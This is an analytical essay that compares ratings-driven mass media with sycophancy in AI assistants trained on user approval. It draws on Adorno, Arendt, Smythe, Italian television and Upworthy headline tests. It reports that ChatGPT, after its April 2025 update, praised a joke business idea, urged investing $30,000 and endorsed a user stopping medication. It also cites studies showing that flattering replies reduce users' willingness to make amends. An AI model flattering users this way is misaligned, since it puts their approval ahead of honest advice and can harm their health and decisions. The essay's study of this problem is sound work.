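# Mass media made for ratings as a precedent for sycophancy in AI assistants tuned on user approval

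## The comparison between mass media and AI assistants

Critics of commercial television, film and publishing have argued since at least the 1940s that companies that depend on audience size end up changing what they offer, usually for the worse. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno named such businesses "the culture industry" in that decade. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now draw a similar complaint. Developers train them partly on what users like, and the assistants often show sycophancy, which means they agree with, praise or validate people more than the facts or the merits warrant. The comparison treats mass media as a precedent for AI assistants. Pursuing user approval may be making advice worse, as critics say pursuing ratings did to culture.

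NBC's adaptations of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society that keeps its people content with drugs and conditioning, are an example from the mass media side of the comparison. In the late 1970s Deanne Barkley, a producer at the American network, was buying the rights to well-known books after miniseries such as *Roots* became hits, and she commissioned a version of Huxley's novel. The Ringer's *Why Is It So Hard to Adapt ‘Brave New World’?* (2020) describes what followed. NBC planned six hours, cut them to four and then to three, and aired the result in March 1980. In 1998 the network filmed the book again as an 87-minute television movie. Huxley's ending is deeply pessimistic, but the movie ends happily, with two of the main characters escaping and appearing on a beach with their child in the last scene.

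The other example dates from April 2025, just after OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. When a user described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode lists the same exchange next to one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

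A viewer who wanted Huxley and a user who wanted an honest opinion both got something more agreeable. Whether the two cases have the same kind of cause depends on how the two businesses work.

### How a broadcaster earns its money

An advertiser-funded channel gives its programmes away. People who watch the programmes also watch the advertisements, and in doing so, as the UK communications regulator Ofcom explains, they provide the airtime that broadcasters sell to advertisers. The unit of sale is the "impact": one viewing of one advertisement by one member of the audience the advertiser wants. Ten impacts can mean ten people who each see an advertisement once, or one person who sees it ten times, as Ofcom's *The TV Advertising Sector* (2025) spells out. Buyers pay per thousand impacts, according to Thinkbox's *TV ads explained*, a guide for advertisers, so that roughly

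revenue from a spot = (impacts ÷ 1,000) × price per thousand.

In a hypothetical example, an advertiser pays £10 per thousand viewers in its target audience, so a spot that reaches 2 million of them earns £20,000. If a more cheerful ending keeps another 200,000 target viewers watching, the spot earns £22,000, regardless of what viewers thought of the ending.

In practice, agencies traditionally commit a fixed share of their yearly television budget to a broadcaster in return for a share of its impacts and a discount on its average price, and Ofcom reports that many deals now carry volume conditions too. But broadcasters are still selling a number of viewers. In Britain that number comes from Barb, which the large broadcasters own jointly and which meters viewing in about 7,000 households. Its counts help determine the advertising revenue of commercial broadcasters there, which was £4.9 billion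 in 2023, including on-demand viewing.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers first pretrain a large neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies written by people or existing models.

In the next stage, preference tuning, raters compare a model's replies to the same request and mark the one they like better. Nobody can rate every reply a model might produce, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model then scores the assistant's new replies, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

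User approval is only one of several things OpenAI rewards. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and adherence to the company's published rules of behaviour. The April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

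The episode is unusually direct evidence that approval data can push an assistant towards flattery, but OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed.

### Engagement, approval and benefit

Engagement is use, measured by viewers, clicks, time spent and return visits. Approval is a user's or rater's favourable judgement of a reply soon after reading it, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Benefit is how well a programme or reply serves the recipient's interests on reflection and over time. Barb's meters record engagement and thumbs ratings record approval, but neither records benefit, which may take months to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for assistants that serve long-term well-being and point out that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

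*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed their conduct, and others to a version that did not. Those who received the endorsement rated the replies 9% higher in quality, a measure of approval, and said they were more likely to come back, a measure of intended engagement. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A developer who saw only the results for approval and intended engagement would release the flattering version.

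The finding about repair is the weakest of the set. The researchers measured willingness to make amends on a seven-point scale right after a chat, which is only a proxy for benefit. They also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. A longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), reports the lasting effect in its title but found no difference in people's emotional well-being between sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI. Whether a study finds that flattery harms people depends partly on which outcomes it measures.

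Engagement and approval rose together in the quarrel experiment, but they can also diverge. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of posts on the large Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, quotes a user with health anxiety who asked ChatGPT for data on illnesses. ChatGPT provided it without question and offered more, and the user got stuck in the cycle. Any further questions those offers prompted would count as engagement, yet the user disapproved of the replies and thought ChatGPT was terrible for mental health.

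A proxy is a measured quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they want. Thumbs-up clicks are a proxy for an AI developer, who collects them as evidence of good replies. For a broadcaster that sells impacts, the viewers are the product, so ratings measure what it sells. They become a proxy only when somebody cites them as proof that a programme served its public.

### The argument in five premises

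With these terms in place, the comparison becomes an argument whose parts can fail separately.

1. Selection: a producer who earns rewards for a measured response comes to offer what raises that response.
2. Gap: that response differs from benefit.
3. Alteration: pursuing the response changes the thing itself, as well as how many people it reaches.
4. No correction: recipients prefer the altered thing or cannot see the change.
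5. Likeness: an assistant tuned on approval is such a producer.

The conclusion is that the assistant's advice will suffer the distortion that culture suffered.

A scheduler who drops programmes with poor ratings will end up with a schedule that pleases viewers, whatever the scheduler's own taste and without any need for cynicism. Training that favours replies with high user ratings likewise produces an assistant that pleases users, though the process involves no taste.

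Training on approval does harm only when approval and benefit rank replies in opposite orders. The two agree much of the time. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Anderson and colleagues grant that preference training works well where people can judge success at once, as with code that runs or doesn't. But if raters prefer reply X when reply Y would benefit the user more, training on their choice moves the assistant towards X. Such cases are probably rare in debugging and common in advice about a marriage, so the second premise may hold for some uses of an assistant and fail for others.

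The classic statement on alteration comes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In *Between Past and Future*, Arendt (1961) argues that selling cheap copies of a book in huge numbers does not change its nature, but rewriting, condensing and digesting it to make it entertaining does. A cheap paperback of *Brave New World* is still Huxley's novel, while the 1998 film is a different work. Alteration is harder to check in AI assistants because a reply has no earlier original to compare it with. The fair comparison is with the reply the same model would have given if it had not been tuned on user approval, which outsiders seldom see.

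The fourth premise joins two claims with an "or", and the evidence for them differs. Cheng and colleagues support the first claim, since their participants preferred the flattering model. On the second, the security writer Schneier notes in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that participants in this research could not tell sycophantic replies from objective ones and found both equally neutral. In everyday use, though, many people do notice sycophancy. Among the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied, one gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business logic for a startup and concluded that it was a "yes man". Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots or changed their settings to demand criticism. The flattery in the April 2025 update was crude enough to provoke public ridicule, and the update lasted less than a week. Subtler flattery, of the sort that Cheng's participants mistook for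 neutrality, would be more likely to escape correction.

OpenAI's list of reward signals shows a limit to the likeness between mass media and AI assistants. An assistant is trained on user approval along with several other signals, and the developer sets the weight of each and can change it.

### What a precedent can establish

To argue from precedent is to expect a new case to turn out like an earlier one because the two share certain features. How good the argument is depends on whether those features caused the earlier outcome. At best, the precedent suggests a mechanism to look for and where to look for it, for example in how replies change when a developer adds approval data to training. It cannot establish that the same outcome will follow.

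NBC's two adaptations of *Brave New World* are a reason for caution about blaming ratings for changes to a story. NBC depended on advertising in both 1980 and 1998, but only the 1998 version had the happy ending. The Ringer found the 1980 version faithful to the novel, "at times painfully close", and slow for that reason. It also suggests that the book is hard to adapt because it has many ideas and little plot, which has nothing to do with ratings. It is plausible that NBC changed the ending to win viewers, but nobody has shown that it did. Whether the change was for the worse is also open to dispute, since Britt, in *Why Brave New World adaptations are (always) better than the book*, prefers every adaptation, including the 1998 film, to the original.

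Assistants vary too. Later in 2025, Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* described a viral post by a user who had told ChatGPT they planned to quit their job for a terrible business idea. ChatGPT did not encourage the plan. One post can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that chatbots don't always respond with the kind of praise given to the gag gift.

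### Who draws the comparison

Most people who make the comparison cite social media before television. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, finds the incentives of AI companies "partially reminiscent" of those of platforms that optimise for engagement. He simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user pushed back against the assistant's first answer, and had another language model check the assistant's next replies for flattery. It found flattery in around 10% of replies from some systems and more than 50% from others. The test was informal, with simulated users and an automated judge, and it is better evidence of how much the models differ than of why they differ.

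Schneier argues more bluntly that nothing inherent in generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic, that companies chose this for profit, and that governments are about to repeat their failure to regulate social media. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Noshin's co-authors, says in WYSU's *AI's a suck up*, an NPR report, that social media and chatbots both create "addictive, personalized feedback loops". But he doubts that developers necessarily set out to build flatterers, since tuning for helpfulness can accidentally lead to people-pleasing. This disagreement matters for assigning blame, but less for the first premise, which works the same way whether or not anyone intended the result.

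Anthropic also makes the comparison, in broader terms. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI assistant Claude to behave, warns that media and applications "optimized for engagement or attention" can fail people's long-term interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This is a statement of aims from a company with a product to sell, and it doesn't show how far the training achieves them.

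Noshin and colleagues gathered 3,600 user posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users believed sycophancy was a deliberate business decision by OpenAI, meant to hold people's attention, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One quoted user likened it to the features of social networking sites that keep people engaged even when the use harms them. Only about 0.05% of the discussion attributed sycophancy to training on human ratings. These posts show what users suspect, but they are poor evidence of what OpenAI intended. The company's own account of April 2025 describes an unintended effect, caused partly by users' clicks.

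## What it means to commodify culture

To commodify something is to turn it into a product for sale when people did not originally make it to sell. Hawaiian communities once held the luau, a traditional feast, for their own members. A hotel that sells tickets to a nightly luau has commodified it. The word also suggests that selling the thing changes it. According to *The Interface Between the Local and the Global*, a university textbook chapter, commodification turns a cultural attribute into a mass-market product that "may not resemble the original product very much". The chapter's example is Taco Bell, which sells ostensibly Mexican food around the world but not in Mexico.

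Business writers use a similar word, commoditisation, for a different process. A market commoditises when buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable and choose on price, as most people do with table salt. Hotel luaus are commodities in the critics' sense, but the hotels can still compete on the food and the dancing. Commodification also differs from mass distribution, since a public library can lend a novel to thousands of readers without selling it, and a painter can sell a portrait to one buyer.

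To say that culture is commodified is therefore to claim both that it is traded and that it is damaged, and people can accept the first claim and reject the second. The geographer David Harvey considers it undeniable that culture has become a commodity "of some sort". He also describes a widespread belief that a play or a way of life is unlike a shirt or a pair of shoes, and he thinks this belief has some basis beyond wishful thinking. The comparison with AI assistants depends on the claim about damage, because the alteration premise holds that seeking a response from people changes what they are offered. The main critics of commercial culture disagree about what causes the damage.

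### Standard patterns, surface differences

In *The Culture Industry*, Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) criticised mass culture for its standardisation. The two German Marxists, then in exile in the United States, compared film studios with carmakers. They wrote that the difference between Chrysler's range and General Motors' was basically illusory, and so was the difference between Warner Brothers and MGM films. A more expensive film had more stars and costlier equipment, much as a more expensive car had more cylinders. They argued that firms sorted the public by income and made something for each group, "so that none may escape".

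Adorno applied the idea to hit songs in his 1941 essay *On Popular Music*. The chorus has 32 bars, and the melody stays within an octave and one note. Each part begins and ends on the same basic harmonies, whatever happens in between. Adorno concluded that a songwriter could replace the opening of one chorus with that of countless others and lose nothing. He argued that a theme in Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, by contrast, gets its meaning from its place in the movement and would be insignificant alone.

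According to Adorno, the patterns arose when hundreds of songs imitated each successful one and the most successful features became rules. A few large companies then took over the rules and shut out songs that broke them. Cost does not explain this standardization, because an unconventional song costs no more to write than a conventional one. The selection premise describes the early, competitive stage of this process.

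Publishers wanted each new song to be fundamentally the same as the current hits but different enough to be noticed, and they usually settled for a standard song with one distinguishing feature. Adorno called this surface variety pseudo-individualisation, and said it gives mass-produced culture "the halo of free choice". In jazz, for example, a solo break seems spontaneous, but he thought it could only be a disguised version of the standard ending to a phrase. He also thought the labels "swing" and "sweet" let listeners have a preference between kinds of music that were much the same. Adorno and Horkheimer compared the individuality of film stars to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre.

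The notion applies fairly easily to AI assistants. A reply to a business plan can mention the user's product, town and savings and still give the same praise everyone else gets. The individuality would be real if the assistant used those details to decide whether to tell the user to go ahead or stop.

The claim that all commercial culture is alike was easier to believe when a few studios and two radio networks dominated American entertainment. Wasser, in *The Culture Industries*, describes how digital technology and fragmented audiences have transformed the business since the 1980s, but he still considers the original argument's key insights relevant. That argument's account of imitation has probably held up better than its claim of sameness, since producers can copy success within many niches as well as across one mass market.

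Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that works of art "were always wares all the same", and they did not think that selling art was enough to spoil it. Beethoven drove hard bargains over his last quartets, which made no concessions to the market. They thought that an anonymous market had given artists some freedom, because its demands passed through so many intermediaries that no buyer could tell a composer what to write. Adorno (1991) argued in *Culture industry reconsidered*, a late essay reprinted that year, that the culture industry seeks profit more directly, calculating the effect of each product from the start, whereas earlier artists who lived by selling their work had sought profit only indirectly.

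If Adorno was right about this, the danger grows as the audience's response reaches the maker more directly. When Beethoven sold a quartet, he learned little from the sale about which bars people liked. An AI developer can see from a thumbs-up click which reply pleased a user, and can train the model on that click without anyone first exercising artistic judgement.

### Copies and rewritings

In "The Crisis in Culture", Arendt argues that rewriting a book damages culture in a way that selling cheap copies does not. This is part of her larger argument about the difference between culture and entertainment. For Arendt, a cultural object is one that can last, as a cathedral outlasts the people who needed it for worship. Entertainment is a consumer good, which people use up like bread. She saw nothing wrong with that, and she thought it hypocrisy or snobbery for educated people to deny that they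 enjoy the same amusements as everyone else.

People use entertainment up, so the industry constantly needs more, and its producers search all of past and present culture for material. They alter what they find because it is too hard to consume as it is. Arendt blamed this on well-read intermediaries whose job is to persuade the public that *Hamlet* can be as entertaining as *My Fair Lady*, not on the songwriters of Tin Pan Alley, New York's commercial song trade. She did not think that exchange alone destroys culture. Polite society had long treated art as a kind of currency to gain status, which wore the works out but did not destroy them.

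A new hit song therefore harms nothing for Arendt, while for Adorno it is a central example of the problem. They also disagree about price. Adorno and Horkheimer thought that low prices were changing the character of art. They argued that people who paid to attend a concert in the nineteenth century respected the performance as much as the money they had spent, and that free music on the radio removed this reason for respect.

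Arendt's comparison of entertainment to bread suggests that not all flattery from chatbots is a problem. Someone who asks an assistant for silly compliments wants a consumer good and gets one. But if a user asks whether a business plan is sound and gets compliments, the assistant has provided entertainment instead of advice. This is closer to the *Hamlet* rewritten as entertainment that Arendt objected to, because the user wanted something else and may not notice the substitution.

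### The audience as the product

Arendt, Adorno and Horkheimer mostly treated the film, song or book as the commodity. Dallas Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, argued that in media funded by advertising, the commodity is instead the audience. He wrote that advertisers buy audiences "with predictable specifications", such as age, sex, income and home ownership. Research firms check that the broadcaster has delivered what it sold. Smythe compared the programme to the free lunch in an old-time saloon, which brought customers in and put them in the mood to drink. Broadcasters may make the programme with great skill, but they earn their money by selling its audience to advertisers.

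Smythe then claimed, more radically, that audiences work. While people watch, they learn to want particular brands and later buy them, which completes the advertiser's marketing. By his figures, audience members in Canada also paid about three times as much of the direct cost of broadcasting in 1975 as broadcasters and cable operators combined.

Sut Jhally (1982), in *Probing the Blindspot*, accepted that audiences are a commodity but thought that Smythe had not proved it. He set five tests for a commodity in the Marxist sense: it must be useful to its buyer, exist objectively, have a price in exchange, come from labour that adds value, and belong to someone. Audiences pass the price test, since advertisers pay different rates for different viewers. In the late 1960s the American network CBS cancelled popular programmes, including those of Andy Griffith and Ed Sullivan, because their audiences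 were disproportionately old, rural and poor. Smythe's theory predicts such cancellations, unlike the theory that broadcasters simply give the public what it wants.

Ownership is the hardest test, because nobody owns a viewer. Jhally answered it with a dispute from 1973, when Rogers Cable of Toronto began deleting commercials at random from the broadcasts of stations in Buffalo, New York, under a proposal that would let Canadian cable companies insert their own advertisements. Three Buffalo stations threatened to sue. Canadians could still watch the stations' programmes, but the stations stood to lose the chance to sell those viewers to advertisers. The legal action failed, though the random deletions stopped. The case shows that broadcasters treat access to an audience as property, but not that they own the audience.

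Jhally rejected the claim that audiences work for advertisers. In Marx's theory, productive labour adds value to what it makes. Smythe had said consumers produce their own capacity to work, but Marx held that this capacity is worth what it costs to keep a worker and family alive. If shopping added further value, workers would have to sell their capacity for more than it was worth. Jhally tentatively suggested that viewers might instead work for the broadcaster, with programmes as their wages. The observation about who pays for what does not depend on this dispute, which matters mainly within Marxism.

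He also drew a distinction that Smythe's ally Bill Livant had blurred. All mass media gather audiences, but only media that carry advertising sell them. A cinema showing *Star Wars* sells seats to an audience, while a television channel showing the same film uses it to produce an audience for advertisers. The content can be identical, so knowing what a company sells does not tell us whether it has altered the content. Similarly, an AI company's contracts determine whether it sells its users or sells to them, but an assistant sold by subscription can still flatter its users.

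### Everyday life as raw material

Textbooks now apply the idea well beyond art. One is Stanley Baran and Dennis Davis's *Mass Communication Theory*, which Oxford University Press calls the most widely read introduction to media theory. Baran and Davis write that media companies take everyday culture out of context, repackage it and sell it back to the people who live it, and they list five consequences.

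A detective drama, for example, shows a narrow range of what police officers do, with many murders and little paperwork. It then dramatises this material so that each case has a chase or a confession. Marketers promote the programme in everyday life through advertisements on buses and merchandise for children. The people who run the industry may not know what effects this has, or may deny that it has any. The disruption takes many forms, and some are slow. A child might copy a stunt the next morning, while a viewer might take years to form an exaggerated idea of how common murder is.

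These claims need different kinds of evidence. A researcher could test the claims of narrow selection and dramatisation by comparing scripts with police records. The claim of disruption is about viewers, so studying scripts cannot prove it. The charge of ignorance or denial is about what executives believe. It fits OpenAI poorly after April 2025, because the company published an account of how its update had gone wrong.

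The textbook version avoids one difficulty in the older theories, because nobody needs refined taste to see that a drama misrepresents police work. But it has trouble explaining why selection itself is bad, since every account of police work leaves things out, even a good documentary. The complaint has to be that commercial selection leaves out what matters to viewers' understanding, and that requires some view of what they need to know.

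### Four hard cases

A cheap paperback of *Hamlet* is the easiest case for Arendt, because the words are the same and so the work is intact. Adorno and Horkheimer could reply that a reader who paid almost nothing will respect the play less, but that would be a change in the reader, and their only evidence for it is their description of nineteenth-century audiences.

Abridgements are harder to judge by Arendt's test. She included condensing among the changes that affect a work's nature, yet theatre companies regularly cut *Hamlet* to a length that audiences will sit through, and most productions would fail a strict reading of the test. It seems better to ask what the cuts remove. *Hamlet* is still recognisably the same play without the ambassadors Claudius sends to Norway, but without Hamlet's doubts it would be an ordinary revenge story.

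Cutting a play leaves the full text available, so abridgement alone seems unlikely to destroy the work. The danger must be that the entertaining version replaces the original, because people read only the digest or theatres stop staging the full play. Arendt called it an open question whether great authors can survive an entertaining version of what they have to say. It is therefore easier to show that a work has been altered than that it has been destroyed, because showing destruction also requires evidence that people no longer read or see the original.

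Film adaptations differ in how much they alter. Arendt's list includes changes made "in preparation for the movies", and no film can keep everything in a novel. But NBC's 1980 version of *Brave New World* stayed much closer to Huxley than the 1998 version, which has a happy ending. A film that kept every line of *Hamlet* would alter the play less than many stage productions do. Arendt's test works best for measuring how far two versions differ, and commercial motive is a separate question. Adorno and Horkheimer noticed a harder case, novels written "with an eye to the film". Such novels are shaped for film as they are written, so there is no unaltered version to compare.

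The hotel luau creates the opposite problem, because selling the feast changes it even if the hotel keeps every dish and every dance. A community gathering becomes a performance for paying strangers, when part of what defined the feast was who attended. Arendt built her test for durable objects such as books and buildings, and it misses damage to a relationship. Critics who object to selling culture at all have their strongest case in customs like this.

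Advice is somewhere between the book and the feast. Part of its value comes from what the adviser says, which a price need not change, and part may come from the adviser having nothing to gain. But people have paid doctors and lawyers for centuries without concluding that paid advice is always corrupt, and charging for an assistant's replies doesn't show that they are worse.

### Taste, active audiences and the missing original

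Many readers suspect that these critics simply disliked popular entertainment, and for some of them the suspicion is fair. Dwight Macdonald's *A Theory of Mass Culture* divided Western culture into the "High Culture" of the textbooks and a "Mass Culture" manufactured for the market, which included detective stories, comic books and the movies. Macmillan's *Surveying the Cultural Landscape*, a media textbook, describes the common picture of culture as a skyscraper, with fine art at the top and soap operas, rock music and video games on the lowest floors, and warns that this hierarchy limits how people discuss culture.

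Adorno tried to avoid the charge of snobbery by denying that serious music is more complex than popular music. He observed that works by Haydn and his contemporaries are rhythmically simpler than stock jazz arrangements. He distinguished the two kinds of music by whether a piece follows a standard scheme. But he compared typical hit songs with Beethoven and set aside bad serious music, which he granted could be just as rigid and mechanical. Comparing the best of one kind with the average of another cannot show that the kinds differ. In his later essay, he answered accusations of snobbery by pointing out that influencing millions of people does not guarantee quality. This is true, but it only justifies raising the question of quality.

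This objection is stronger against Arendt's wider theory, which ranks works by how long they last, than against her test. The test compares an original with its rewritten version, which requires no such ranking. Someone who prefers *My Fair Lady* to *Hamlet* can still see that a cheerful *Hamlet* is a different play. The test applies just as well to a comic strip that a studio softens for television.

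Defenders of popular culture also reply that audiences are not passive. The British cultural studies scholar Stuart Hall distinguished viewers who accept a programme's intended meaning from those who adapt it to their own circumstances and those who reject it. The media scholar Ien Ang invited readers of a Dutch women's magazine to write about the American soap opera *Dallas*, and received 42 letters. Some letter writers enjoyed the series while mocking it, and others found its emotions true to life despite the implausible plots. The television scholar John Fiske argued that people pick the products they can use in their own lives and reject others, often to the industry's surprise. According to the encyclopedia article *Culture Industries, Media as*, later research on audiences supports the general point that people interpret the same programme in varied ways, sometimes opposed to what its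 makers intended.

This is strong evidence against Adorno and Horkheimer's claim that sound film "leaves no room for imagination or reflection". Adorno later allowed that people often see through what they are offered, though he thought they wanted the deception anyway. He also conceded that research had not conclusively shown harmful effects, and offered instead the analogy that steady drops hollow the stone. Measurements of those effects have to come from other sources.

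Fiske's point about active interpretation weakens claims about the public more than claims about the product. A viewer who laughs at the happy ending of the 1998 *Brave New World* has interpreted it actively but still hasn't seen Huxley's ending. Fiske's point also supports the selection premise, because producers can learn what to imitate only if audiences choose some things and reject others. Active interpretation does weaken the "no correction" premise, because people who notice a change may discount it or look for the original, much as some Reddit users checked ChatGPT's answers against those of its rivals.

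The remaining objection is that there was never a pure original to distort. The encyclopedia article credits the Welsh critic Raymond Williams with removing the theory's nostalgia for a pure age of artistic freedom. Adorno largely agreed about the history, writing that the independence of art had rarely existed "in an entirely pure form". Shakespeare wrote for a theatre that sold tickets, and *Hamlet* reworks an older story.

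Any argument that assumes culture was once free of commerce fails here. Arendt's comparison doesn't depend on that assumption, because it concerns only how a later version differs from an earlier one, which may have been just as commercial. But the history of *Hamlet* also shows that rewriting a story for a paying audience can improve it. Altering a work is objectionable only when the new version serves people worse than the old one, so the alteration premise supports a complaint only if what audiences respond to can differ from what benefits them.

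## How measuring an audience changes what it is offered

Broadcasters, newspapers and social media companies choose what to offer partly by measuring who responds, and economists and psychologists have studied the results. Their research makes it possible to test the first four premises (selection, gap, alteration and no correction) on the media themselves. The evidence is strong for selection but patchier for the claim that audiences end up worse off. Competition for readers seems to have improved American newspapers after 1870.

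### Why rival channels show the same thing

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of how broadcasters choose programmes. Each viewer in the model likes one type of programme and switches off if no channel shows it. Channels that show the same type divide its viewers equally, and each channel tries to attract as many viewers as possible.

Suppose that 70 of 100 viewers want light entertainment, 20 want drama and 10 want science, and that channels of the same type split their viewers equally. The first channel shows light entertainment and gets 70 viewers. The second does the same, because half of 70 is 35 and drama would bring only 20. A third light channel would still get 23.3 viewers, but a fourth would get only 17.5, so the fourth channel shows drama. The next three channels show light entertainment. The science viewers have nothing to watch until at least the eighth channel,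 which would get 10 viewers with any of the three types.

Three separately owned channels would leave 30 of the 100 viewers with nothing they want, although three channels could serve everybody. A single company that owned all three would serve everybody, since a second light programme would only take viewers from its first. This argument for monopoly fails if fans of drama and science would watch light entertainment when nothing else was on, because the monopolist could then attract all 100 viewers with one light programme and save the cost of the other two. The economist Jack Beebe concluded in 1977 that the best arrangement depends on what viewers prefer and how many channels there is room for.

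*Is Having More Channels Really Better?* presents a later model of commercial television in which broadcasters choose the quality of a programme as well as its type, and may choose lower quality when they have more competitors. In Steiner's example, three light channels split equally the audience that one channel had, so each has a third of the advertising income to spend on its programme.

The channels in Steiner's model measure their audiences correctly and give most people what they like. The model therefore supports the selection premise without relying on the culture-industry critics' low opinion of popular entertainment. It doesn't support the alteration premise, because the types of programme are fixed and the fourth channel's drama is ordinary drama. It also assumes that each channel shows everyone the same thing, so it doesn't apply to a product tailored to one person.

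### Viewers who care more

In 1977 the economists Michael Spence and Bruce Owen pointed out that a channel funded by advertising counts its viewers but ignores how much they care about a programme. An advertiser gets the same exposure from a viewer who would hardly miss the programme as from one who has waited for it all week.

Suppose that in the example above each drama viewer would pay 5 for a drama, while everyone else would pay 1 for their favourite type. Drama is then worth 20 × 5 = 100 to its viewers, and light entertainment is worth 70 × 1 = 70. A single channel funded by advertising still picks light entertainment, because 70 viewers bring in more revenue than 20 do. If the channel could charge viewers what a programme is worth to them, it would pick drama. Under advertising, programmes with small, keen audiences are the most likely to disappear.

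Advertisers pay more for some viewers than for others, as the CBS cancellations showed. The premium depends on how much those viewers might spend on the advertised goods, which has little to do with how much they love the programme.

This is one way the gap premise can be true. The viewers in the example know exactly what they want and choose it whenever they can. Engagement and benefit differ only because the channel counts viewers without measuring how much each one gains.

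### Berlusconi's channels

Italy offers a natural experiment for estimating how large such effects are, which can't be determined from models. For several years in the 1980s, some towns there could receive commercial entertainment channels while similar towns nearby could not.

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi launched Canale 5 in 1980 by having formally independent local stations broadcast the same programmes at the same time. By 1984 he had bought two rival networks, and the group later took the name Mediaset. Its channels showed foreign series, soap operas, cartoons, sport and light entertainment, and carried no news programmes until 1991. RAI, the state broadcaster, had a public-service mandate and gave most of its time to news, education and political discussion. By 1987 Mediaset roughly matched RAI's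 audience and led the advertising market. The selection premise predicts this contrast, although the two broadcasters differed in legal duties as well as income.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, used this expansion to measure the programmes' effect on viewers. In 1985 about half the population received a good signal from Mediaset's transmitters. Reception depended partly on where the transmitters stood, which could reflect the wealth or politics of a place, and partly on whether hills blocked the signal. The researchers calculated the signal each municipality received and the signal it would have received with no obstacles. They compared places within the same local area that differed in reception because of the terrain.

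Durante and colleagues found in their 2017 working paper that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 (a measure of how much signal strength typically varied between towns) raised the vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by about 0.85 percentage points in his first election, in 1994. Effects of similar size appeared in every national election up to 2008. By 2013 the effect on Forza Italia had disappeared, and the same towns leaned towards the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. Durante suggests in the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) that television had accustomed people to simple language, which both parties' leaders used.

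The results on skills are better evidence of whether viewers benefited than the results on voting, since a vote for Forza Italia is not a harm. A 2012 OECD survey tested the numeracy and literacy of Italian adults. Among people who had been under ten in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with scores lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth of one in literacy. Those with a stronger signal were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. There was no significant effect on the test scores of people who were older when the channels arrived.

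These estimates are imprecise. The numeracy loss is about 15 points on the test, but the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 1 to 30, and the literacy result falls just short of statistical significance. Military records covering all Italian men born between 1973 and 1978 gave similar results on a broader psychological test, which makes a chance result less likely. The losses may also have come more from what children stopped doing, such as reading, than from the content of the programmes. Durante and colleagues cite earlier research in which educational television seemed to help children, so television probably isn't harmful in itself.

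Even with these doubts, the study offers evidence of television's effect on viewers, which ratings don't measure. In 1987 an advertiser could see that Mediaset was popular, but the effect on children's arithmetic became measurable only a quarter of a century later, too late for schedulers to use.

### Twenty-five headlines for one story

Mediaset filled its schedule with entertainment without rewriting existing programmes. Headlines are a cleaner test of whether editors alter existing material, because they can change a headline without changing the story.

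Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, built its audience by testing headlines. Its editors commonly had to write 25 for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and recorded which got the most clicks. In one headline for a video, Upworthy asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and 0.92% of the people who saw it clicked. In another for the same video, Upworthy asked readers who supported the troops to give up 12 minutes, and 0.21% clicked.

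*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering about 54,000 headlines and 205 million views. The study counted the positive and negative words in each headline and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

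The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a million views produced about 13,900 clicks, and one more negative word would have added around 320. No individual reader would notice the difference, but an editor who always keeps the winning headline will still drift towards words like "wrong", "bad" and "awful", even without preferring gloomy headlines. Robertson and colleagues found, however, that positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines Upworthy tested. The pressure towards negative words was one of many, and longer and simpler headlines also did better.

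Matias, Munger and colleagues, who published the data, later warned that Upworthy's software may not have randomized visitors properly in 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports that seven research teams repeated their analyses without those tests and that none of their findings changed materially.

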